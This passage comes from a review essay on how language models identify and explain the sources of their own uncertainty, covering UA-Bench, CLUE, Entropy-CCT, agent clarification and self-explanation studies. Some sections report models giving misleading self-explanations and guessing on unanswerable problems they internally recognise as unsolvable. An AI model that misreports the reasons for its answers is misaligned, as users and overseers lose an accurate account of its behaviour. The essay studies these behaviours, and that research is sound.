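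Extra text can also have the opposite effect. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty in models that use retrieved documents, added ten random documents to ten retrieved ones. On two of three datasets, most systems became less certain and less accurate. The two results are compatible because the random documents in *URAG* competed with useful ones. But together they mean that nobody can predict the effect of unrelated text on Nan and colleagues' questions without testing it.

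GPT-4o's improvement is therefore the best evidence that the auxiliary model can identify useful missing knowledge, because an unrelated passage would be unlikely to raise accuracy by about 40 percentage points. The evidence for Llama3-8B is much weaker. Its entropy fell by only 13% to 14%, and Soudani and colleagues found that irrelevant passages reduced disagreement by more than that, although they used different models, questions and measures.

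### Is there a correct label?

Nan and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't precisely measure the labels' accuracy. They argue that no established benchmark exists, that another language model's judgment would be unreliable, and that human annotation is subjective and hard to scale. They also decline to use AmbigQA's labels as the standard, because a question that annotators consider ambiguous may not be ambiguous to the model.

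They are right about AmbigQA, but the lack of correct labels doesn't explain the missing controls. Resampling the original questions, adding unrelated passages, and giving passages to questions labelled ambiguous need only the labels the auxiliary model has already assigned.

Researchers can also introduce a known source of uncertainty into a question. *Why Don't You Know?* does this in its 539 matched sets. Nobody has yet reported running Nan and colleagues' method on these sets. The entropy threshold would be an obstacle, because models often answer the ambiguous versions consistently, and the method would discard those questions before they reached the auxiliary model. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain entropy, since these questions produce little of it, but an assistant that used the same filter would fail to ask the user for a clarification it needed.

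*What Is a Clarification?* proposes labels that depend on the model. For each ambiguous question, the researchers give the model the annotators' clarifications one at a time and count how many of the correct answers it reliably produces. The model should abstain if it produces none, answer if it produces one, and ask what the user meant if it produces two or more. For example, "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" has different answers for the 1967 and 2016 films, but a model that reliably produces only one of them should give that answer rather than ask which film the user meant.

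These labels identify the best response, which doesn't always show the source of the uncertainty. A model might recognise that a question could refer to two films and not know the answer for either. The label would be "abstain", although Nan and colleagues' label "both" would describe the problem better.

### Newer models reading their own answers

The models that Nan and colleagues tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and no one has published a direct replication of their repair tests on newer models. The closest later study is *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026). It tested six models, including Qwen3-14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by showing each one ten answers it had sampled for each AmbigQA question. The model then chose whether to answer, abstain because it lacked the facts, or ask a clarifying question. If it asked one, another model played the user and replied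 based on an intended meaning hidden from the first model.

Reading the samples raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the questions it answered from 43% to between 59% and 64%, depending on the prompt, with the same three options available in both cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved much less, from 67% to between 68% and 70%. Most of the improvement in the Qwen3 models came from abstaining on questions they would have got wrong. This shows that they could use disagreement to detect unreliable answers, which is easier than working out what caused the disagreement. Baan and colleagues report that distinguishing when to clarify from when to abstain "remains challenging".

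Baan and colleagues also tested clarification without asking the models for a diagnosis. Replacing each ambiguous question with an annotator's clarified version raised accuracy from 59.1% to 68.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 33.1% to 33.7% for Qwen3-8B. They conclude that the weaker models often lacked the facts needed to answer the clarified question. Clarification can therefore fail to improve accuracy even when the original question was ambiguous.

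*What Is a Clarification?* then tested Baan and colleagues' method on four models, including GPT-5.5, using its own model-specific labels. In most settings, the method did little better than choosing the same response every time. An alternative called CircleClar did better overall. It has the model list plausible answers, write a clarification for each that would make it correct, and answer each clarified question several times. It then chooses a response based on how many of the listed answers the model reliably gives again. The labels come from a similar procedure, which probably gives CircleClar an advantage. Still, CircleClar applies clarifications before deciding whether a question is ambiguous for the model, while Nan and colleagues' auxiliary model has to infer this from the original answers alone.

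## Asking models to name the source of their uncertainty

Nan and colleagues had a second model read the answers and label the source of the disagreement. Researchers can also ask the answering model itself, which may have information that its answers don't reveal. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, test how well models do this. Their benchmark, UA-Bench, has over 3,500 questions from six datasets, and they ran it on 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The prompt tells the model to reason step by step and then give exactly one of three responses:

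- **An answer**, if it is very confident that the question has a single correct answer and that it has found it.
- **"Data Uncertain"**, if the question is ambiguous or leaves out information, so that no amount of knowledge or reasoning could settle it.
- **"Model Uncertain"**, if the question has a single correct answer but the model isn't confident of producing it without outside tools.

Each label implies a next step, either asking the user or using a tool. But the labels are broad. "Model Uncertain" covers both missing knowledge and weak reasoning.

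### How UA-Bench sets the correct label

"Data Uncertain" is correct if the question was selected or altered to be unanswerable. For knowledge tasks, these questions come from SelfAware, a dataset introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). Its creators collected 2,858 questions from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable. For reasoning tasks, the unanswerable questions are mathematics problems with a necessary premise removed.

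"Model Uncertain" is correct when a question has an answer but the model fails to give it, so the correct label can differ between models. The answerable knowledge questions come from GAIA and MuSiQue, which normally require web searches or supplied documents. The models have neither, and the most accurate one answers 32.3% correctly. The answerable reasoning questions are olympiad-level mathematics problems.

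Each label has its own F1 score, which combines how many of the right cases the label catches with how often it is right when the model uses it. For "Data Uncertain", let *r* be the share of unanswerable questions that receive the label and *f* the share of failed answerable questions that wrongly receive it. The formula then simplifies to:

F1 = 2*r* / (1 + *r* + *f*)

For "Model Uncertain", the two groups of questions swap roles. A model that labeled every question "Data Uncertain" would have *r* = *f* = 1 and would score 66.7 out of 100 for data uncertainty and 0 for model uncertainty.

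| Model | Knowledge, data | Knowledge, model | Reasoning, data | Reasoning, model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 69.8 | 4.0 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |

GPT-4o had the highest average of the two scores on knowledge tasks (72.4), and Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest on reasoning tasks (84.4). Qwen3-8B's 69.8 is only 3 points more than it would get by labelling everything "Data Uncertain".

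Qwen3-8B's score of 4.0 for model uncertainty means that it used that label for only 2% to 4% of the answerable questions it failed. For the rest, it either gave a wrong answer or chose "Data Uncertain". Only choosing "Data Uncertain" misattributes the uncertainty, and the scores don't show how often the model did this. Under the formula, its data score of 69.8 is consistent with choosing "Data Uncertain" for anywhere from 0% to 87% of its failures.

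Wrong answers could easily account for most of the failures. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave five models puzzles that required combining a set of numbers to reach a target. Without special instructions, the models almost never declined, even at a difficulty where Qwen3-8B got more than 65% wrong. Telling the models to admit when a puzzle was too hard helped some of them, but more than 80% of the futile attempts on the hardest puzzles remained. A low model-uncertainty score may therefore mostly reflect overconfidence.

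A high score can also mislead, because the scoring treats declining to answer as failing the question. It then counts "Model Uncertain" as correct even if the model could have given the right answer. This probably happened fairly often on knowledge tasks, where Ren and colleagues found that models were more accurate when the prompt forced them to answer. GPT-5 mini got only 2.4% of these questions right, compared with 15.6% for the older GPT-4o mini.

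### Do reasoning models expect every problem to have a solution?

The most extreme result came from Qwen3-235B on reasoning tasks. Its non-thinking version scored 84.8 for model uncertainty, while its thinking version, a reasoning model, scored 0.0. Their accuracy was similar, at 78.9% and 80.0% respectively. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning teaches a model to expect that a solution exists, so it attributes its failures to defects in the question.

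They didn't test this explanation, and its two parts are hard to reconcile. A model that expects a solution should keep trying or give a wrong answer, and should be less willing to call the question defective, not more. The score of 0.0 shows only that the thinking version stopped using "Model Uncertain" for its failures, which is consistent with either behaviour.

Results across models are also mixed. UA-Bench includes five sizes of Qwen3, each in a thinking and a non-thinking version. On reasoning tasks, the thinking version scored lower on model uncertainty at all five sizes. On knowledge tasks, it scored higher at three of the five, including Qwen3-8B, where the score rose from 4.0 to 35.6. GPT-5 mini, also a reasoning model, had the best model-uncertainty score of any model on reasoning tasks.

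Training experiments provide better evidence. As a baseline for their method, Ren and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct only on answerable mathematics problems. The model's data-uncertainty score on reasoning tasks fell from 68.6 to 21.4. By the formula, it recognised at least 52% of the unanswerable problems before this training and at most 24% after it. This supports the idea that training on solvable problems makes a model treat every problem as solvable, but not that the model then finds fault with the question.

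Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found the same effect in four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said "I don't know" to 30% of a set of unanswerable mathematics problems before reinforcement finetuning and to 8% afterward. When the researchers made 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded "I don't know" on those, the figure after training was 85%. The rewards can explain the drop without a learned expectation, because if every training problem has an answer, a guess sometimes earns a reward and abstaining never does.

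The drop in abstention seems widespread. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average across 20 datasets. But a model's final label may leave out something the model had already detected. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), the source of UA-Bench's incomplete mathematics problems, found that reasoning models often identify the gap early in their traces but don't settle on that conclusion. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that these models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain.

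### Training models to choose the right label

As a remedy, Ren and colleagues trained models on all three responses. They started with ordinary mathematics problems and had GPT-5 mini rewrite some of them, either removing essential information or making them extremely hard to solve without a computer. A second model checked whether each rewritten problem still had a unique answer. The training set contained 2,852 ordinary problems, 554 incomplete ones and 1,594 very hard ones.

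The reward is +1 for a correct answer or a correct label, 0 for "Model Uncertain" on an ordinary problem, and −1 for anything else. If a model has probability *p* of solving an ordinary problem, its expected reward is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 for answering and 0 for "Model Uncertain". Answering is therefore better only when *p* is above one half, so the model can get more reward by tracking its own ability.

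| Model and training | Knowledge, data | Knowledge, model | Reasoning, data | Reasoning, model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before | 67.6 | 7.6 | 68.6 | 23.3 |
| Answerable problems only | 69.6 | 1.7 | 21.4 | 13.3 |
| All three kinds of problem | 69.0 | 20.7 | 68.5 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B thinking, before | 60.8 | 35.6 | 47.4 | 18.7 |
| All three kinds of problem | 71.2 | 54.1 | 66.2 | 60.8 |

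Accuracy rose slightly in every case. Data-uncertainty scores also held steady or improved, so the models hadn't just started labeling everything "Model Uncertain". The models improved on knowledge tasks even though the training used only mathematics.

It is less clear that the models learned to recognise their own limits. The very hard problems were labelled "Model Uncertain" because of how GPT-5 mini had rewritten them, whether or not the model being trained could solve them. The suggested rewrites included extending a problem to a range of a million or asking for many decimal places. A model could learn to associate these features with "Model Uncertain" without assessing its own ability.

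Ren and colleagues describe the trained models' reasoning as more faithful and give the example of a problem about arranging 2,500 kings on a chessboard. Before training, the model couldn't solve the problem and answered "Data Uncertain", on the grounds that the quantity had no closed form. After training, it still couldn't solve the problem but answered "Model Uncertain". The new label describes the problem better, because the problem has a unique answer, but the model may not have become better at assessing its own uncertainty.

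### What the labels show about faithfulness

UA-Bench checks labels against the type of question. It doesn't test whether clarifying the question or supplying the missing knowledge changes the model's confidence. A model could therefore score well by recognising unanswerable questions, without any insight into what drives its confidence. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) makes a similar criticism of SelfAware, arguing that distinguishing its types of unanswerable question mainly takes reading comprehension.

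The choice of datasets makes the shortcut easier. "What do people who are born deaf hear when they think?" is a typical unanswerable question in UA-Bench, and it looks nothing like the answerable questions, which are multi-step and factual. In the reasoning tasks, every grade-school problem is missing a premise and every answerable problem is at olympiad level. A program that identified each question's dataset and never tried to answer any would score 100 for both kinds of uncertainty, even though its accuracy would be zero. Using matched versions of the same question, as *Why Don't You Know?* does, would remove most of this advantage.

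A wrong label is stronger evidence, because a model that misdescribes the question has probably also misidentified the reason for its doubt. Sometimes a wrong label is conclusive. In one UA-Bench problem, Marissa makes ¾ as much chocolate in one hour as Ruiz makes in two, and the question is how much they make together in 12 hours. If Ruiz makes *x* pounds in two hours, the total is 15*x*, but the problem doesn't give *x*. Models often introduced variables like this and then answered "Model Uncertain" because they couldn't determine the values. That label means a better model or a tool could find the answer, but none could without the missing values.

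The opposite mistake is harder to interpret. Another question was which joke was removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day before 2008. Models often called this question vague, although only 29 February 2004 fits, since Wikipedia started in 2001. But a model that doesn't make this connection may really be unsure which day is meant. Its label would then partly identify the cause of its uncertainty, even though the question isn't vague.

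Repairing each possible source of uncertainty separately could show which one made the model unsure. If the model were still unsure after learning the date, but became confident after reading the page's edit history, its claim that the question was vague would clearly have misidentified the cause. The question itself must also be clear, and some MuSiQue questions may be ambiguous without the documents they were written for. "Data Uncertain" would then be the right answer, even though the benchmark counts it as wrong.

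Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, carry out this kind of repair with ten models that read both images and text. They withhold one of two inputs, such as a film's poster, and ask the model what it would answer if it had both. Then they supply the missing input and compare the model's new answer with its prediction. The median predicted rate of changed answers was at most 9.6% in each of the four tasks. The actual rate was 70.1% for identifying a film's genres from its poster and plot summary, and between 7.4% and 34.4% for the other tasks.

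The models also had to state whether the evidence they already had was sufficient. They rarely said it was insufficient, but they were often right when they did. The 70.1% figure probably overstates the effect of the missing input, because adding or dropping a single genre counts as a change and the two answers came from different prompts. Still, actual changes outnumbered predicted ones in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. The experiment measures changes in answers, not confidence, but it shows that models can be badly wrong about whether missing evidence would change their answers.

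### Does separating the sources help an agent ask?

Even an imperfect label could be useful if it helped a model decide when to ask for clarification. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tests this with agents, which take a series of actions to complete a task. At each step, the agent reports two numbers:

- **Action confidence** is how likely its chosen action is to help complete the task, as the agent currently understands it.
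- **Request uncertainty** is 0 if the request is fully specified, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference that they didn't state, and 1 if critical details are missing.

If request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification. Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in two simulated environments, an online shop and a household. For instance, an instruction to put a mug in a particular place became "put a mug somewhere". In the comparison methods, the agent gives a single confidence score, and one of these methods also keeps earlier scores in the agent's history. The table averages results over five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and includes the score an agent would get by always asking.

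| Method | Shop, F1 | Shop, accuracy | Household, F1 | Household, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single score | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Single score, kept in history | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Two scores | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Always ask | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Agents made better decisions about when to ask with two scores than with one. In the household, they were also clearly more accurate than an agent that always asks. But in the shop they were no better than chance on average, and GPT-5.1 asked about complete requests more often than about incomplete ones.

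The improvement may come from the two-score prompt's extra guidance rather than from separating the two sources. All the prompts instructed agents to ask if the goal was ambiguous, but only the two-score prompt defined a scale for ambiguity, instructed the agent to be "meticulous" about unstated preferences, and required it to ask when the ambiguity score was above a threshold. A fair comparison would add the same guidance to the single-score prompts.

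The scores also mean different things in different models. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75, GPT-5.1's F1 on the household tasks fell from 0.74 to 0.07, while DeepSeek's rose from 0.71 to 0.88. Agents that gave two scores made better decisions about asking, but their average task success across the study's five benchmarks was 27.0%, compared with 28.6% for agents that gave one. Matsnev attributes the decline to agents spending their reasoning on whether the request is complete instead of on the task.

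Matsnev's set-up includes half of a crossed-repair test. When an agent asks about an incomplete task, it receives the full request and continues, reporting both numbers at every later step. If request uncertainty measures what its name suggests, it should fall sharply once the agent has the full request. Matsnev doesn't report whether it does.

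## Explaining uncertainty by conflicts in the evidence

A label such as "Data Uncertain" doesn't show a user which part of the input caused the problem. Fact-checkers often need to know this, because a claim may come with several sources that disagree. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) introduce CLUE, a method that explains a model's uncertainty by pointing to agreements and conflicts between a claim and its evidence. They also test whether the explanations follow changes in that uncertainty, which a label alone doesn't allow.

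### How CLUE works

The model receives a claim and two evidence passages and gives one of three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is neutral. The method then has four steps:

1. The researchers take the probabilities the model gives to the three verdicts and calculate their entropy. This is 0 bits if one verdict has all the probability and 1.58 bits if all three are equally likely.
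2. They look for words that the model processes together. In the model's final layer, they pick the attention head (a component that controls how much each token draws on the others) that matters most for the verdict. A clustering algorithm groups tokens that have strong attention between two parts of the input, and each group gives a pair of text spans.
3. GPT-4o labels each pair "agree", "disagree" or "unrelated".
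4. The original model receives the three highest-scoring pairs in its prompt, gives its verdict, and explains how each pair affects its confidence.

Suppose the claim is that vitamin D prevents colds. One passage reports "fewer infections" among people who took the vitamin, and the other reports "no difference" from a placebo. CLUE might pair these two phrases and label them "disagree", and the model would then write that this conflict makes it less certain.

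A second version also steers the model's attention while it writes. In 100 attention heads, it cuts the weight on every token outside the chosen spans to 1% of its usual value, then rescales the weights. To choose the heads, the researchers switched off each one in turn on 300 examples and kept those whose removal changed the entropy most.

The spans come from an attention head that matters for the verdict, but that head may not matter for uncertainty. The model might attend mostly to a phrase that strongly supports the claim, while a qualification elsewhere makes it uncertain. When Sun and colleagues checked 150 pairs by hand, they also found that 35 contained an incomplete or vague span, such as "D" for "vitamin D", and that GPT-4o had mislabelled 21. The explanations repeated 13 of those labelling errors.

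A more basic limitation is that CLUE allows only one kind of reason. Its prompt requires an explanation based on the three pairs, even if the model is unsure because the evidence is limited or contradicts what the model learned in training. Sun and colleagues acknowledge these other sources and restrict their work to uncertainty from conflicts in the evidence.

### A faithfulness test with inserted words

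Sun and colleagues test the explanations by inserting a random word into the input and checking whether the explanation mentions it. The idea comes from *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), which looks for insertions that change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) points out a flaw in checking only whether the answer changes. A shift in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can count as important, while a shift from 1% to 49% counts as unimportant. The paper's Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) instead measures how far all the probabilities move and correlates this with whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. To score well, explanations have to mention the words that matter and leave out the ones that don't.

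Sun and colleagues' version, Entropy-CCT, replaces the movement in probabilities with the change in entropy. For example, if the probabilities of the three verdicts go from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the effect is large under the original CCT, 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the entropy doesn't change, because the model is as sure of the new verdict as it was of the old one.

For each claim, the researchers pick four nouns or verbs at random and try three random adjectives or adverbs in front of each, which gives 12 altered inputs. For each one, they record the absolute change in entropy, Δ*u*, and whether the explanation contains the inserted word. The score is the correlation between the two:

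*r* = [(mean Δ*u* if mentioned − mean Δ*u* if not) / SD(Δ*u*)] × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of inserted words that the explanations mention, and SD is the standard deviation over all the insertions.

The table gives an invented example with six insertions into the vitamin D claim, starting from an entropy of 0.90 bits.

| Inserted word | New entropy | Absolute change | In the explanation? |
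| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| severe | 1.20 | 0.30 | Yes |
| reportedly | 1.00 | 0.10 | Yes |
| rarely | 0.70 | 0.20 | No |
| blue | 0.90 | 0 | No |
| quietly | 0.90 | 0 | No |
| wooden | 0.90 | 0 | No |

The average change is 0.20 bits for the words in the explanation and 0.05 for the others. The standard deviation is 0.115 and *p* is 1/3, so *r* = (0.15 / 0.115) × 0.471, or about 0.61. If the explanation had mentioned "blue" and "quietly" instead, *r* would have been −0.61.

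### Results

The researchers used 600 claims each from HealthVer, which pairs health claims with short extracts from scientific abstracts, and DRUID, which pairs real-world claims with passages from the web. For comparison, they used an ordinary prompt instructing the model to find the three most influential pairs of spans itself and explain how they affect its confidence.

| Dataset and model | Ordinary prompt | CLUE, prompt only | CLUE with steering |
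| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthVer, Qwen2.5-14B | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| HealthVer, OLMo-2-13B | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| HealthVer, Gemma-2-9B | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| DRUID, Qwen2.5-14B | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| DRUID, OLMo-2-13B | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| DRUID, Gemma-2-9B | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

Ordinary prompting scored below zero in all six settings, so its explanations tended to mention the inserted words that had less effect on entropy. CLUE scored above zero in all six, and steering always improved the score.

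Four of the six steered scores, all three on DRUID and Qwen's on HealthVer, differ from zero at the 1% level in the researchers' significance test. But the test treats the 7,200 insertions in each dataset as independent, although each claim accounts for 12 of them. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), which uses a similar test, notes that results for the same example are correlated and calculates its margins of error by resampling whole examples. In the worst case, the 12 insertions for a claim would be no more informative than one, and a correlation would have to reach 0.08 to be significant at the 5% level. The three steered scores on DRUID would remain significant, but Qwen's on HealthVer would not.

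Ordinary prompting sometimes scores above zero. With three evidence passages instead of two, Qwen scored 0.08 on HealthVer with the ordinary prompt and 0.13 with steering. With two passages, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, scored 0.12 with the ordinary prompt and 0.18 with steering. The 0.12 was higher than any CLUE score in the main experiment, so the choice of model may matter as much as the method.

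CLUE's advantage also doesn't show that the models can identify the causes of their uncertainty. CLUE gives the model spans that receive a lot of attention. If an inserted word falls inside one, the explanation may repeat it because it is in the list, and words in those places may also be the most likely to change the entropy. The extraction step would then make the explanation more faithful, even if the model couldn't identify the causes itself. Giving the model randomly chosen spans would help to test whether the extraction step is responsible. Even with the list, the models often left pairs out of their explanations, which covered at most 44% of the supplied pairs on average in the main experiment. OLMo's explanations covered only 8% on DRUID without steering.

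### Human ratings

Twelve people ranked Qwen's explanations of 40 claims on helpfulness, coverage, consistency, lack of redundancy and overall quality. Each person chose among two CLUE explanations and one from the ordinary prompt, so random ranking would have put a CLUE explanation first about 67% of the time. CLUE explanations came first 68% to 76% of the time, depending on the criterion, compared with 25% to 33% for the ordinary prompt. For overall quality, the figure was 68%, and the average ranks were nearly equal, at 1.91 and 1.93 for the two versions of CLUE and 1.97 for the ordinary prompt.

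The raters also rarely agreed with each other. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), 18 of the 20 agreement scores were below 0.16.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) summarises a later study in which people decided whether to accept a model's verdicts. The study found no significant difference in usefulness between explanations of the model's uncertainty and explanations of its verdict. Participants could also open the evidence, and 64% read both passages for every claim, which may have made up for weaknesses in either kind of explanation.

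### What Entropy-CCT measures

Even the highest correlation in the main experiment, 0.102, is small. Whether an explanation mentions a word accounts for about 1% of the variation in entropy changes. Sun and colleagues describe each increase of 0.01 as adding about one percentage point to the chance that an explanation names an influential word. That conversion works only if the groups are roughly equal in size. If explanations mentioned just 5% of the inserted words, a correlation of 0.10 would mean that they mentioned the more influential half of the words only about 4 percentage points more often than the less influential half.

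Mentioning a word is also a crude proxy for calling it important. An explanation gets the same credit for calling "blue" irrelevant as for naming it as a cause of the uncertainty, but gets no credit for recognising the effect of "severe" if it uses the synonym "serious". The test also doesn't check the direction of the change, because it uses the absolute change in entropy. A model could write that a word made it less certain when the word had made it more certain, and the score would be the same.

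The larger problem is that inserting a random adjective does not create a conflict in the evidence. If two passages contradict each other about vitamin D, a good explanation of the model's uncertainty would describe the contradiction and probably leave out an inserted word like "wooden". Many insertions are also strange. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* had a language model rate altered sentences for naturalness and kept only the top 5%, because many in the top 20% were still highly unnatural. Sun and colleagues describe no such filter. A strange word may change the entropy by confusing the model, which has little to do with how the model weighs evidence.

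Entropy-CCT also covers only confidence based on token probabilities. An explanation could closely track the entropy of the verdicts and still be wrong about why the model outputs "60% sure".

A high score on one faithfulness test doesn't guarantee a high score on another. In a separate experiment on written reasoning, Sun and co-workers trained models to do better on one test at a time. Among tests that alter the input or the reasoning, improvements on one usually didn't carry over to the others. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* also warns that its word-insertion test can reveal unfaithful explanations but can't estimate how common they are overall.

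### Removing the cited conflict

A crossed-repair test would be more direct, because it would remove the conflict that the explanation cites. Suppose the model's entropy is 1.3 bits and its explanation attributes the uncertainty to the conflict between "fewer infections" and "no difference". An experimenter could change "no difference" to "a similar reduction" and measure the entropy again, then restore the passage and repair a conflict that the explanation didn't cite, such as a disagreement about the dose. If the entropy fell to 0.6 bits after the first repair but only to 1.2 bits after the second, the explanation would have cited the conflict that had more effect on the model's uncertainty.

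The experimenter should also resolve the cited conflict in the opposite direction, by changing the first passage to report no reduction. If the conflict was the main cause, the entropy should fall in both cases, even though the verdicts would probably differ. Rewording a passage without resolving the conflict would show how much of the change in entropy comes from editing alone.

Nobody appears to have published this test. The closest studies change the evidence but include no model explanations to check. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, found that adding an incorrect document to a correct one raised average entropy in all six models, but placing a correct document before an incorrect one lowered it in four. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) also reports that conflicting evidence made models less certain on some topics and more certain on others. So an explanation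 can correctly describe a conflict in the evidence but be wrong that the conflict made the model uncertain.

### Two tests of self-explanation

Researchers have tested explanations of decisions more thoroughly than explanations of uncertainty. Two of the studies on decisions, which share a first author, seem to reach opposite conclusions.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four facts, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Each model made a prediction for every possible combination of facts, so the researchers knew exactly which combinations led to each answer. They then asked the model how to change the facts so that it would give the opposite answer, and tested the proposed change in a new conversation.

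With no further instructions, the models usually proposed edits that worked but were much too large. OpenAI's o3 always succeeded, but when it had to make a house expensive enough to change its prediction, it chose the largest possible house with the most rooms and floors in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models tended to change too little. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest edit in more than 32% of cases on any task.

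The reasoning models could compare the sizes of edits almost perfectly in a separate test, so arithmetic wasn't the main cause of their failures. In 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the researchers never saw the model try to predict its own answer to the edited question. Instructing it to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanations help others predict its behaviour. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about health, business and ethics. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question, usually one that differed in one or two facts. The five models did this once with the original answer alone and once with the explanation as well.

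The measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 75% to 83%, the gain is 8 points out of a possible 25, so NSG is 32%. The explanations helped on average for all 18 models, with an NSG of 11% to 37%. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight ahead into four men and swerving into four women. It went straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

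These results are compatible because the 2025 test requires much more precision. Suppose a model rates a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as high risk and would switch to low risk at 124. Asked for the smallest change that would switch its rating, it answers 132, which fails because it would still rate the patient as high risk. But if it also explains that high blood pressure was the main factor, a reader can still correctly predict that it would rate a similar patient with a reading of 110 as low risk.

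When the researchers in the second study replaced a model's explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer, average NSG, which had been between 30% and 36%, fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another capable model could supply by working out which facts were likely to matter, rather than from self-knowledge. The earlier task, finding the smallest edit, depends much more on a model's knowledge of its own behaviour. The models in the 2026 study are also newer and might do better on that task, although stronger models had no clear advantage on it in 2025.

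Neither study asked models to explain their uncertainty, but the 2026 method could be adapted to CLUE. A second model would predict how much the entropy would change if an experimenter removed a particular conflict, once after seeing the explanation and once without seeing it. The experimenter would then be making the kind of change the explanation is about, instead of inserting random adjectives. Mayne and colleagues criticise random insertions because they often produce irrelevant or incoherent inputs.

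In a preliminary analysis, Mayne and colleagues also found that explanations tended to improve predictions more when the model stated higher confidence. If this also holds for explanations of uncertainty, they will be least informative when the model is least sure, which is when a user most needs them.

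## What happens to confidence when evidence or wording changes

Entropy-CCT inserts a random adjective, and it's hard to predict how this small change should affect a model's confidence. Other researchers have made changes whose proper effect is easier to judge. Removing the passage that contains the answer should make a model less confident, while adding pages of Shakespeare before a mathematics problem should make no difference. Most of these experiments measure confidence without asking the model to explain it.

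### Removing the passage

The simplest experiment of this kind is in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026). It uses 400 questions from SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a short phrase in an accompanying passage. GPT-4o mini answered each question ten times with the whole passage, ten times with no passage, and ten times with each of three excerpts of different lengths, all taken from the beginning of the passage.

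For each set of ten answers, Van Buuren calculates the answer entropy and the share of answers that match the most common one. The paper calls this share "confidence", but it measures how often the answers agree, and Van Buuren did not ask GPT-4o mini how sure it was.

On a subset of 148 questions that depend on the passage, accuracy fell to 0.05 when the model had no passage, but the agreement rate was still 0.52. Entropy followed the loss of accuracy more closely. However, much of this pattern follows from how van Buuren chose the subset, which guaranteed that entropy would rise. A question qualified only if its entropy was close to zero with the full passage and at least 0.5 without it. With ten samples, this means that all ten answers agreed when the model had the passage and at most eight agreed when it didn't.

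The agreement rate also changed more than the comparison suggests, falling from 1 to 0.52. It can't fall as far as accuracy, because the most common of ten answers always has a share of at least 0.1. Over all 400 questions, entropy still predicted accuracy better, but it explained at most 5.7 percentage points more of the variation.

Van Buuren also measures how much of the entropy a passage removes. If *H*₀ is the entropy without a passage and *H* the entropy with one, the share removed is (*H*₀ − *H*)/*H*₀, or zero if entropy rises. The full passage removed about 80% on average. This measure is a source attribution based on an intervention, because it estimates how much of the variation in the answers is due to missing evidence. But the experiment has no unrelated passage for comparison, and Soudani and colleagues found that even an irrelevant passage can make a model's answers much more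 consistent.

### Consistent wrong answers

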